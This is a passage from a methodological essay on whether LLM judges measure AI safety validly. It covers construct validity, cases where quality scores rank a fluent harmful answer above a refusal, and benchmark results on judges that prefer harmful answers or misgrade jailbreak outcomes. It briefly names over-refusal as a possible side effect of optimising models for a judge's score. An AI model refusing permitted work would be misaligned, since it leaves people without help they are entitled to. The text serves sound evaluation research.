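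Some evaluators combine definitions. StrongREJECT, a benchmark for attacks that get past a model's refusals, scores refusal together with how specific and convincing the answer is. Companies that release safety judges generally write their own categories. Chehbouni and colleagues note that the exact criteria follow each company's policies, though most cover violence, hate speech, sexual content, weapons, drugs, suicide and crime. They also argue that such judges may rely on signs only loosely related to safety, such as whether the model refused. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to documenting LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often reduce complicated ideas of harm to a yes or no.

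A better judge will not settle which definition of safety is right. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) make a similar point about fairness in computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold several different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it, so disputes that seem to be about formulas are really about values. They ask researchers to state which understanding they are measuring, but don't require everyone to agree on it first. A safety evaluator can do the same by replacing "safer" with, for example, "less likely to supply usable instructions for fraud".

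Averaging over raters can hide this kind of disagreement, and so can replacing them with an LLM judge. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that LLM judges tend to produce higher agreement than human annotators, even on contested subjects such as hate speech. Some of the human disagreement on these subjects was informative, so higher agreement does not necessarily mean better measurement.

### Seven aspects of construct validity

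Once the evaluator has chosen a definition, several kinds of evidence can show whether the scores match it. Jacobs and Wallach brought together seven aspects of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. They treat validity as a matter of degree rather than a checklist. The right-hand column of the table shows how each aspect applies to a safety judge.

| Aspect | What it concerns | A check on a safety judge |
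|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible | Read some verdicts and see whether plain refusals pass and plainly dangerous answers fail |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Compare the rubric with the harms named in the claim |
| Convergent validity | Whether the scores correlate with an established measure of the same construct | Compare the verdicts with competent people's labels of harm |
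| Discriminant validity | Whether the scores also pick up other constructs | Make an answer longer or more polished without changing the harm, and see whether its score moves |
| Predictive validity | Whether the scores predict related facts that did not go into them | See whether models with worse scores have more confirmed cases of misuse |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the scores support well-founded hypotheses about the construct | Remove a model's safety training and see whether its score gets worse |
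| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores | Watch whether developers who optimise for the score produce models that refuse too much |

Jacobs and Wallach use a study by Obermeyer and colleagues to show how a measure can be accurate but wrong for its purpose. Some American health programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and several of the models that select patients predict future costs as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. The study found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to measure. Using a quality score as a stand-in for a safety score carries the same risk.

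Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, as a coherence score leaves out harm. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores, as when wordy questions on a mathematics exam lower the scores of poor readers. A quality judge used to evaluate safety may have both problems, since it can miss harm and give polished responses higher scores.

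Chehbouni and colleagues found that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent evidence. Text-generation researchers had long treated human ratings as the gold standard, and the new judges were meant to replace human raters, so agreement with those raters seemed the obvious test. Collections such as SummEval and Topical-Chat already contained the ratings, so researchers only had to compute a correlation. Kane's worry about convenience seems to apply here. The field also tested reliability heavily, because language models were known to give varying answers, but paid much less attention to the other aspects of validity.

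Convergent evidence, such as a judge's correlation with human ratings, is only as good as the measure the judge is compared with. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that evaluations followed no shared practice, gave vague instructions and often left their criteria undefined. They also cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the raters are very uncertain.

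Jacobs and Wallach warn of a "false sense of security" when two measures correlate but neither has been well validated. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that do the same, but the correlation wouldn't reveal that some arrests are mistaken and many crimes don't lead to an arrest. Two LLM judges that both look for apologies would agree with each other for a similar reason.

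Discriminant evidence is especially important for safety claims. If quality and harmlessness rise together in most of the data, a judge of either will correlate with labels of both, and only responses that are high on one and low on the other can show which one it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined both convergent and discriminant validity across 56 AI benchmarks and found, among other things, limitations in safety benchmarks.

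### What researchers assume when they use an LLM judge

Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the popularity of LLM judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. Scale and savings are reasons for wanting a judge to work, but only the first two assumptions could make a verdict of "harmful" more likely to be correct.

The assumption about human judgment is the one that correlation studies test, though only for the kind of judgment their raters made.

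Researchers often assume that a model is capable of judging because of its skill at related tasks or the explanations it gives for its scores. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies of these explanations checked whether they were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the model reached its score. A convincing explanation therefore provides little more than face validity. A judge's training data may also include the public benchmarks researchers use to validate it, though nobody has thoroughly investigated how much this inflates its results.

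Using LLM judges at scale causes problems when the same or a closely related model writes the training data, labels the preferred answers and grades the finished model. Developers may end up with a model that scores well with the judge but isn't safe. Once a cheap judge becomes standard, it also influences which problems researchers work on and what they mean by "safety". Chehbouni and colleagues place this influence under consequential validity, along with lost income for crowd workers and the energy that large judges consume. They grant that automation could spare people from reading traumatic material, which is an advantage in safety work.

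### How a quality ranking can reverse a safety ranking

Suppose a user asks for a message that would trick an elderly person into revealing bank details. One model declines in a single clear sentence. Another writes a fluent, well-organised message that does what the user wanted. An evaluator has both answers scored from 1 to 5 for relevance (whether the answer addresses the request), coherence and harmlessness. Plausible scores, invented for illustration, would be:

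| Answer | Relevance | Coherence | Quality (mean of the two) | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Fluent compliance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The scam message ranks first on the quality scores and last on the harmlessness scores. Every score in the table is correct. The message is more relevant to the request and better developed than the refusal, and these same qualities make it dangerous.

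Combining quality and harmlessness makes the winner depend on the weights, as with Tao and Li's blended prompt. If harmlessness has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the refusal scores 3(1 − w) + 5w = 3 + 2w and the scam message scores 5(1 − w) + w = 5 − 4w. The refusal wins only if w is more than 1/3. Averaging relevance, coherence and harmlessness equally gives harmlessness a weight of exactly 1/3, so the two answers tie at 3.67.

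The reversal also occurs when comparing whole models. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 such requests and complies with 10, model B refuses 40 and complies with 60, and every answer gets the scores in the table. Model A then averages 3.2 for quality and 4.6 for harmlessness, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 for model B. A researcher who reported the quality score as a measure of alignment would conclude that B was better aligned by one point.

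High overall agreement with people does not rule this out. A test set might contain 1,000 pairs of answers, including 50 pairs that respond to harmful requests and in which people always prefer the refusal. If a judge chose the harmful answer in all 50 but agreed with people on 850 of the other 950, its agreement rate would still be 85%.

Real judges may behave better than this. Developers train many language models to approve of refusals, and a judge built on one might give a polite refusal full marks for relevance. The two rankings would then agree, but partly because the refusal was well written. A model that refused just as reliably in four blunt words might lose marks for style, which would make it look less safe. A researcher can find out which happens only by testing the judge on pairs in which quality and safety conflict.

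### Giving G-Eval a safety criterion

A defender of G-Eval could reply that nobody needs to use coherence to measure safety, because G-Eval accepts any criterion. A researcher can replace the definition of coherence with "Harmlessness (1–5)" and a suitable description, then run the same procedure.

Giving the judge a rubric about harm is a sensible way to build a safety judge, and it removes the crude form of the reversal, in which the rubric doesn't mention harm at all. But this creates a new instrument, with a new rubric and new evaluation steps, which the model writes from that rubric. The inputs also change, from news articles with summaries to harmful requests with answers. Only the procedure stays the same, including the weighting of ratings by probability. The original correlations are some evidence that this procedure can produce useful scores, but they do not show that the new scores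 measure harm.

The new steps can determine which definition of safety the judge applies. For "harmlessness", a model might write "Check whether the response declines the request", "Check whether the response attempts the task" or "Consider whether a reader could act on the information". The answer about hiding income would pass under the first and third of these steps and fail under the second. A researcher who never reads the steps leaves that choice to the model. A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a definition first, editing the steps to match it and using the same steps for every model in the comparison.

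Even the retained parts of the procedure may suit safety less well. Liu and colleagues weighted ratings by their probability to break ties between summaries. On a harmlessness scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), an answer that the judge rates 5 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 scores 4.6, as does one that it rates 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The difference between them hardly matters for ranking summaries, but someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know that the judge gave the first answer a one-in-ten chance of the worst rating.

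*LLJ Cards* asks researchers who introduce new criteria to explain how they validated them, and those who reuse old criteria to consider whether the new setting affects them. On Kane's approach, the amount of new evidence needed depends on how much the claim has changed, so frequent prompt adjustments need not lead to endless work. A researcher who slightly rewords the coherence prompt can rerun it on the SummEval summaries and check whether the correlation holds. But SummEval has no harmlessness labels, so a researcher who switches to that criterion needs new human labels, made under the same definition that the new rubric uses.

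## Whether skill at judging quality carries over to safety

A defender of quality judges may think it excessive to require new human labels whenever the criterion changes to harmlessness, since someone who proofreads novels well can probably proofread a cookbook without a new test. If skill at judging quality carries over to judging harm, the G-Eval and MT-Bench results would be indirect evidence for a safety judge, and a researcher could use fewer new labels.

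### The case for carrying over

LLM judges are unusually general. G-Eval used the same procedure for news summaries, chat replies and factual errors, changing only the prompt, and its scores correlated with human ratings on all three. Deciding whether an answer explains how to break into a house draws on the same abilities, because the judge still has to read the answer and compare it with a rubric. Harm may even be easier to judge, since people can disagree more about whether a paragraph flows than about whether it contains working instructions.

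Models have also improved a great deal since 2023. GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at finding factual inconsistencies in summaries, so a model much more capable than GPT-4 might be better still, and might also be better at finding harm.

Finally, a researcher comparing two training methods only needs to know which one produces the safer model. A judge that overstates every model's rate of unsafe answers by ten percentage points will still rank the models correctly.

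Researchers can test the assumptions behind using such a judge for safety. If judging is one general skill, judges that do well on chat should also do well on safety. If better models make better safety judges, newer judges should agree with human safety labels more often than older ones. If judges' safety rankings are reliable, different judges should put the same models in the same order, and experts should agree with that order.

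### The same judges on chat and on safety

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, tested 12 automated graders (seven LLM judges and five reward models) on both chat and safety. Each test item has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The grader is right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. The chat items are 444 pairs of answers in 7 languages, which people had already ranked. The safety items are 914 pairs in 10 languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer to an adversarial request.

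| Grader | Type | Chat accuracy (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | LLM judge | 74.77 | 61.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 74.55 | 26.30 |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 73.65 | 14.35 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 72.97 | 37.57 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 72.41 | 42.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 70.83 | 7.76 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 70.45 | 40.41 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | LLM judge | 68.47 | 47.74 |
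| OffsetBias 8B | Reward model | 67.57 | 25.26 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Reward model | 63.53 | 81.70 |
| URM 8B | Reward model | 63.29 | 64.14 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | LLM judge | 63.06 | 53.87 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.42, so these results do not support the assumption that accuracy on chat predicts accuracy on safety. They also do not show that good chat judges are bad at safety, because with only 12 graders, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six, and the chat scores are so close together that their order is noisy.

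General ability is a slightly better predictor of skill at judging safety. The four OpenAI models rank in the same order on safety as on a set of mathematics problems, with GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5 last. Across all 12 graders, though, the correlation between mathematics and safety is −0.03.

Confusion can't explain GPT-3.5's low score. A judge that couldn't tell a refusal from a harmful answer would be right about half the time, but GPT-3.5 was right about one time in thirteen, so it must have responded to some difference between the answers and preferred the wrong one. Writing quality is an unlikely reason, because Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent than the harmful answers, which they had machine-translated. They suspect that the adversarial requests made the task hard. Another possibility is that the judges rewarded the harmful answers for doing what the user asked, just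 as a quality score would favour the scam message over the refusal.

A high overall average can hide poor performance on safety. GPT-4 did worse than guessing on safety, but its score of 74.56% on the whole benchmark was still the second highest of the 12 graders.

Models of the same generation did much better on *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), which pairs a refusal with a harmful answer for each of 1,442 harmful requests. When asked to pick the better of the two, GPT-4 Turbo chose the harmful answer or failed to choose in 6.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 20.5%. These pairs were probably easier than MM-EVAL's. The requests had no attack added to them, and Mou, Zhang and Ye made the harmful answers blatant by writing an opening sentence that agreed to the request and having an older model continue from there. The two benchmarks also differ in their languages and judge prompts, so the gap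 in results has no single obvious cause. Still, a researcher who had tested GPT-4 only on SG-Bench's pairs would have greatly overestimated how well it would do on MM-EVAL's.

Mou and colleagues also asked models to label single answers as safe or unsafe. Claude 3 Haiku got 7.7% of the labels wrong, GPT-4 Turbo 15.1% and the weakest model 50.1%. Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to only 0.28% of the plain requests but got 26.7% of the labels wrong. So a researcher can't choose a safety judge by looking for a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, either.

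### What the larger judge benchmarks can add

*RewardBench* (2024) combines chat, reasoning and safety in one test of reward models. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of RewardBench's answer pairs come from MT-Bench and a similar chat benchmark, so a good overall score partly repeats the quality validation. The safety pairs cover both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should not, which is sensible because a judge that always prefers the refusal will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. A single safety average would hide this difference and make the judge look mediocre on both.

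*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for training. An overall benchmark score can therefore mislead even when it is used for its intended purpose.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench from new human prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it on average, and they report that its scores correlate strongly with performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new benchmark has 1,865 cases in six groups, including safety, and most cases have one good answer and three bad ones. Guessing on those cases gets 25%, compared with 50% on the old benchmark, which could account for some of the drop. A safety score of 45% would therefore be worse than guessing on the old benchmark but well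 above it on the new one. Anyone choosing a safety judge needs the score for the safety group, because strong results in the other five groups could hide a weak safety score in the overall average.

The question of carry-over is more pressing for models trained specifically as judges. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) compared such judges with GPT-4. They did better than GPT-4 on test data similar to their training data, but the study concludes that they can't replace it in general, because there will always be new domains and tasks that their training didn't cover. The researchers also left out one planned comparison because a trained judge could no longer follow general instructions well enough. This is a serious weakness for safety evaluation, because the argument for carry-over depends on the judge following a new rubric.

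A model specialised in evaluation can judge safety better than a general model. Prometheus 2 8x7B, which is specialised in this way, beat GPT-4 by almost 19 points on MM-EVAL's safety pairs, although the two scored about the same on chat.

### Giving the judge a written safety policy

A defender could reply that comparisons like these are unfair to a judge whose prompt doesn't explain what counts as harm. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a testing framework from Microsoft, shows how a general model performs when the prompt does explain it. The team had seven models play a general chatbot, a financial specialist and a medical specialist. A simulated user with one of 32 personalities tried to draw harmful responses from each of them in conversations capped at five to seven turns. GPT-4o then judged each of the 6,300 conversations against a written policy on sexual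 content, misinformation or violence, and the team reported the share of conversations with at least one harmful turn.

Jindal and colleagues cited the MT-Bench study as their reason for using GPT-4o. On its own, this would be another case of borrowed validation. But they also had three in-house safety experts assess the judge. Agreement was above 0.8 for every evaluation prompt on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance, and values that high are usually regarded as strong. This is direct evidence that GPT-4o could apply these policies to these conversations, and it doesn't depend on the MT-Bench study.

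The experts worked for the organisation that built the framework, so an outside panel might have read the policies differently. The result also covers only three kinds of harm, but it contrasts sharply with GPT-4o's 37.57% on MM-EVAL's safety pairs. A model can evidently identify harm in one setting and choose harmful answers in another. The written policy may well be the main reason for the difference, although the languages, the format and the difficulty of the material also differed.

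The structure of the rubric matters too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Five of them used the same underlying model, yet their agreement with human labels differed substantially. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller criteria and combines the scores, did best on all five measures and both datasets. StrongREJECT, whose rubric is also split into parts, did well throughout. The methods that asked for one overall judgment tended to do worse.

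This supports part of the case that skill carries over, since a general model with a well-organised rubric can judge harm well. It also limits what an earlier validation can show, because that validation tested the model and prompt together. HarmBench's judge, a separate classifier trained on human-labelled data, was also competitive, so good agreement doesn't require a general model.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) is a good example of how to check a safety judge, although its tests are dated because they used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It compared automated scores with human scores for answers produced under many different attacks. The two StrongREJECT judges, one using a prompted rubric and the other a trained model, had a smaller average error than every other automated judge in the comparison. They also had almost no bias, meaning their scores were not consistently higher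 or lower than people's.

More usefully for comparing attacks, StrongREJECT's scores were not far from the human scores on any attack. Of the earlier judges, only HarmBench matched this. A judge with a small average error can still be badly wrong about one attack, leading a researcher to think that attack much stronger or weaker than it is. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT also ranked the attacks in nearly the same order as people did. Its developers designed it for harmful answers and tested it on them, so its success is not evidence that a summary judge would do as well.

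### Whether a newer model is a better safety judge

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, compared older and newer judges directly. Their benchmark, SaLAD, contains 2,013 photographs with ordinary questions. In about half of them, the photograph shows a danger the question doesn't mention, and a good answer has to point it out. For example, one user asks whether a potted plant improves the look of the room, and the photograph shows the plant on top of an air conditioner, from which it could fall. To choose a judge, the team compared four models' judgments with the majority vote of three human annotators on a balanced subset of the data.

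| Judge | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.50 |
| GPT-5 | 83.25 |

The newer models' rate of agreement with people was about ten points lower. Lou and colleagues explain that the GPT-5 models put too much weight on whether an answer strictly violated the written safety warning that came with each question.

One example suggests that the judge's prompt was partly to blame for its errors. A woman on a treadmill is looking at her phone, and the user asks whether her plan to run five kilometres is feasible. The answer offers general training tips and doesn't mention the danger of using a phone while running. GPT-5 called this safe because nothing in it contradicted the warning. The benchmark's definition makes it unsafe, because the answer ignored the risk. But GPT-5's verdict was correct under a literal reading of its prompt,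 which said that an answer is safe if it does not contradict the warning *or* if it tells the user about necessary precautions.

GPT-4o seems to have agreed with people more often by guessing what the team meant. A more capable model may follow a rubric more exactly, which helps only when the rubric is right. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 because it was newer would have made the measurement worse, though with a corrected prompt GPT-5 might have agreed with people more often than GPT-4o.

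The 93.85% agreement also depended on how much help the judge had. For the dangerous questions, the prompt included a warning that named the hazard, so GPT-4o could match an answer to a known danger without having to spot the danger itself. On SIUO, an older benchmark whose reference answers mostly lack explicit safety reminders, its agreement with people was 85.03%. When Lou and colleagues asked for finer labels on SaLAD, such as whether a warning was generic or named the actual risk, agreement fell to about 75%. They then had people grade several representative models instead.

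### When rankings survive and when they don't

The results in SG-Bench support the argument from rankings. Mou and colleagues normally graded answers with Llama Guard, a model built to classify content as safe or unsafe. As a check, they also had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3 grade six models' answers to harmful requests embedded in attack prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge labelled harmful.

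| Judge | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT | InternLM2 7B | ChatGLM3 6B | Qwen1.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 10.48 | 14.86 | 30.28 | 34.82 | 37.94 | 43.88 |
| GPT-4 | 13.21 | 16.19 | 32.38 | 36.42 | 49.13 | 61.28 |
| Claude 3 | 29.31 | 29.83 | 45.11 | 55.16 | 59.79 | 70.54 |
| ChatGPT | 28.96 | 38.74 | 41.20 | 41.92 | 53.06 | 64.91 |

All four judges rank the six models in the same order, from Llama 2 as the safest to Mistral as the least safe. But ChatGPT's failure rate is 14.86% when Llama Guard is the judge and 38.74% when ChatGPT judges itself. A company that only released models with failure rates of 20% or less would release ChatGPT if it used Llama Guard or GPT-4 as the judge, but not if it used either of the other two.

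The gaps between models also depend on the judge. ChatGPT is half a point worse than Llama 2 when Claude 3 is the judge, and nearly ten points worse when ChatGPT is the judge. A paper that reported the size of an improvement, and not just its direction, would therefore report a different figure with each judge.

The identical rankings call for some caution, for two reasons. First, the six models come from several developers and differ widely in safety, with failure rates from 10% to 44% even on the most lenient judge's figures. That makes them easier to rank than two versions of one model trained by slightly different methods, which would usually be much closer together. Second, Mou and colleagues compared the four judges only with one another, so a mistake that all four shared would not show up.

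Their human check of Llama Guard does not fill this gap. On a sample of 300 harmful requests, Llama Guard agreed with people 93.92% of the time about whether the *request* was harmful. The benchmark then used it to judge whether *answers* were harmful. This is a small extrapolation within safety, and it shows that a judge can be used beyond what its validation covered even without moving from quality to harm.

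*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which includes a comparison with experts, tested 12 commercial models on dangerous chemistry and biology. It gave each model two scores from 0 to 100. The defence score rates how well a model resists an automated attacker that increases the pressure over five rounds, and higher is better. The harm score rates how complete, practical and novel the dangerous content is when a model complies, and higher is worse. GPT-4o mini graded both, and five judges from other developers regraded a sample.

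On defence, four of the five other judges had a rank correlation above 0.79 with GPT-4o mini on individual conversations, and the fifth reached 0.641. On harm, the five correlations were lower, from 0.416 to 0.581. The judges agreed more on the ranking of the 12 models than on individual scores. The correlation between GPT-4o mini's ranking and the average of the other judges was 0.988 for defence and 0.776 for harm.

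Some of the agreement on defence may come from empty replies, which are easy to score. FUSE gives them near-full marks, and three of the Claude models returned them in more than two-thirds of their turns. Still, Jin and colleagues sensibly suggest that the difference arises because judging how usable a dangerous protocol is leaves more room for opinion than noticing a refusal.

That fits wider research comparing LLM and human judges, such as *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which covered 20 language tasks. Jin and colleagues summarise such research as showing that the two kinds of judge agree less on open-ended assessments than on verifiable ones. If so, it may be more useful to distinguish between what a judge can check and what it has to estimate than between quality and safety, since both involve some of each.

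The harm ranking also depends on the choice of judge. The main judge, GPT-4o mini, gave answers from OpenAI's GPT models harm scores that were 7.9 points higher, on average, than the other judges' scores. For other developers' models, the difference was between 1.4 and 2.6 points. GPT-4o mini therefore made the GPT models look about five or six points more harmful relative to their competitors. The average harm scores of all 12 models fall within an 8.6-point range, so a bias of this size could move a model most of the way from one end of the ranking to the other.

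Three experts in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harmful answers without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed closely with one another. The judge's rank correlation with their average scores was 0.777 for defence and 0.627 for harm. Both are at least as high as the correlations G-Eval reached on the SummEval summaries.

GPT-4o mini scored the conversations 23.8 points higher for defence than the experts did, which made the models look safer. It also scored the answers 18.4 points higher for harm, which made the content look more dangerous. A single correction for leniency or strictness would not fix both errors.

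The judge's error was also larger on conversations it rated less safe. Its defence scores were about 17 points above the experts' on conversations it called safe, 31 points above on those it called borderline, and 40 points above on those it called unsafe. If the judge overrated every conversation equally, the ranking of models would stay the same. With this uneven error, a model with a few disastrous failures could gain more than a model with many mediocre results, and might overtake it.

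Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge is fit for ranking models but not for measuring absolute risk. That seems fair for defence when the models score far apart. The evidence is thinner for harm, because 50 answers spread over 12 models is only about four per model. That is enough to check the order of individual answers but not the order of the models.

### Which skills transfer, and for which harms

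The ability to read an answer and apply explicit criteria seems to carry over to safety. General models have agreed well with people about whether an answer is a refusal, whether a conversation breaks a written policy on violence, sexual content or misinformation, and whether advice mentions a hazard already named in the prompt. In each case, people had spelled out what to look for and compared the models' verdicts with human ones.

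A judge's general sense of which answer is better carries over to safety much less reliably. On MM-EVAL's adversarial requests, several judges with respectable chat scores preferred the harmful answer most of the time. Technical severity is also difficult for judges to rate, at least in chemistry and biology, where the judges disagreed with one another about how useful dangerous content would be and rated it far more useful than experts did. The same may be true of other subjects where only a specialist would recognise the dangerous details.

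A model's good record at judging quality is a reason to shortlist it as a safety judge. That record is no basis for estimating how many harmful answers the model will miss, because two of the graders on MM-EVAL scored about one point apart on chat but 47 points apart on safety.

Stronger judges may close part of the gap. FUSE used mostly small, cheap models, and GPT-5 has been superseded, so today's best models could be much better at grading severity. But nobody can infer that from their general ability, given how GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o on SaLAD. The expert checks in SAGE and FUSE also covered a narrow range of harms: sexual content, misinformation, violence, chemistry and biology. SG-Bench includes stereotyping and invasions of privacy, but its judges were never compared with people on those answers, so the only evidence of their accuracy there is how much they agree with one another.

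## Measuring the judge's error rates against human safety labels

To learn how many harmful outputs a judge misses, a researcher has to have people label some of the outputs it grades. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 requests. The chatbot gives 200 harmful answers (2%), and an LLM judge grades all 10,000 with these results:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
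| Harmful answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The 40 harmful answers that the judge passes are false negatives, and the 490 safe answers that it flags are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, which is 160/200 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes, which is 9,310/9,800 = 0.95. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, which is 160/650, or about 0.25. Although the judge passes 95% of safe answers, most of its flags are false positives because there are 49 safe answers for every harmful one.

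A judge's precision depends on how common harmful answers are. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that take audio input, people labelled 186 of 500 answers harmful. The judge flagged 183 of those and 43 of the safe answers, for a precision of 81%. If only 2% of answers were harmful, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 13%.

Some papers also divide by the wrong total. *SARSteer* gives the false negative rate as 3 in 500, but only the 186 harmful answers could be false negatives, so the rate is 1.6%. The same error matters more in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how time framing and language affect safety. It reports false negative and false positive rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, dividing both by all 270 labelled answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful and 75 safe. The judge therefore missed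 about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, although the paper's table describes it as "rarely too strict".

### Choosing the outputs, the raters and the rubric

The labelled outputs should come from the setting where the judge will be used. If the judge will grade a new model's answers to attacks in Hindi, people should label that model's answers to those attacks, and the judge should grade the same answers with its final prompt. Comparing two models requires labelled outputs from both.

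A random sample of answers shows how common harm is, but it may contain few harmful answers. In the example, 500 random answers would include about ten harmful ones. The researcher can add answers that are likely to be harmful or hard to judge. Chehbouni and colleagues ask in *LLJ Cards* whether a test set includes such cases. The added answers help measure sensitivity, but they would inflate the estimated rate of harm unless the researcher gives them less weight.

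The count should also include outputs for which the judge returns no usable verdict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 210 short answers to science questions. The judge returned no usable verdict for 30 of them, including all 14 answers to each of two questions. Dropping such cases may remove the material that the judge handles worst.

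Experts are necessary when the label depends on specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical protocol would work or whether medical advice is dangerous. The three experts consulted by Jin and colleagues had an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 on how well models resisted the attacker and 0.85 on how dangerous the content was. Without the experts' labels, the team might not have noticed how far GPT-4o mini's scores were from theirs.

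Relevant knowledge can come from outside academia. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with other annotators, and another in which annotators' demographics influenced their labels of hate speech. Researchers should therefore report who the raters were as well as how many.

Raters should work independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model wrote the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on a staged method of safety training, two of the authors labelled 200 answers under these conditions. Hiding the model kept them from favouring their own method. But people who design an evaluation may fail to recognise the same harms that the evaluation misses, so outside raters would have been a stronger check.

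The rubric has to specify where harm begins. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a useful procedure in which three trained experts reviewed a rubric for each prompt. They checked that it covered the harm requested, drew a clear line between harmful and permitted behaviour, treated exemptions consistently, had no missing or contradictory criteria, and was clear enough to apply. When they labelled the answers, they saw the general definition for that type of harm but not the prompt's own rubric, so a mistake in the rubric could not carry over into the human labels.

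Researchers should keep every rater's label, including those that the final label overrules. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests safety judges that output a probability of harm, used two annotators to label 200 answers. They disagreed on 29, and the team resolved these by using one designated annotator's labels. A fixed rule is better than deciding case by case, but 29 disagreements is a lot when the most important finding is based on ten harmful answers. Using the other annotator's labels could have changed the number of harmful answers.

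### Labelling what the judge passed

People would find most of the harm by reading only the 650 flagged answers, and would avoid the much longer task of reading the other 9,350. This would give the judge's exact precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody would read the 40 harmful answers it missed. If the researcher treated the 160 confirmed cases as all the harm, the judge would appear to have perfect sensitivity and the rate of harm would appear to be 1.6%.

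Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test only to patients who screened positive. In a safety comparison, it favours whichever model produces harm that the judge misses.

Labelling 200 flagged and 200 passed answers is better, but pooling them as if they were one random sample creates a new error. The flagged answers would contain about 49 harmful ones and the passed answers about one, with a 42% chance of none. In the pooled sample, the judge would appear to have flagged 49 of 50 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 98%. Its specificity would appear to be about 57%, because flagged answers make up half of the sample but only 6.5% of all answers.

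The remedy is to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose people label all 650 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the 9,350 passed ones, and find four misses in the passed sample. Each answer in that sample represents 9.35 passed answers, so the estimate is 37 misses in total and a sensitivity of 81%. This is close to the truth but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 94% even after people have read 1,650 answers.

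A researcher can narrow the interval by concentrating on passed answers that could plausibly be harmful. For one part of its sample, *Jev-as-a-Reward* drew on a pool of 94.5% refusals and 5.5% substantive answers, and used these shares as weights. Weighting lets people read more of the substantive answers, where misses are more likely, without distorting the overall estimate.

Using a stronger LLM judge to search for misses would be cheaper still, but *Jev-as-a-Reward* suggests that different models can overlook the same harms. People identified ten harmful answers that the automated scoring had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both among the strongest models of 2026, each caught only one of the ten, and both caught the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on answers with uncertain scores, catching eight of the nine harmful ones. The ten confidently passed answers are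 a small sample, and some of the human labels may be wrong.

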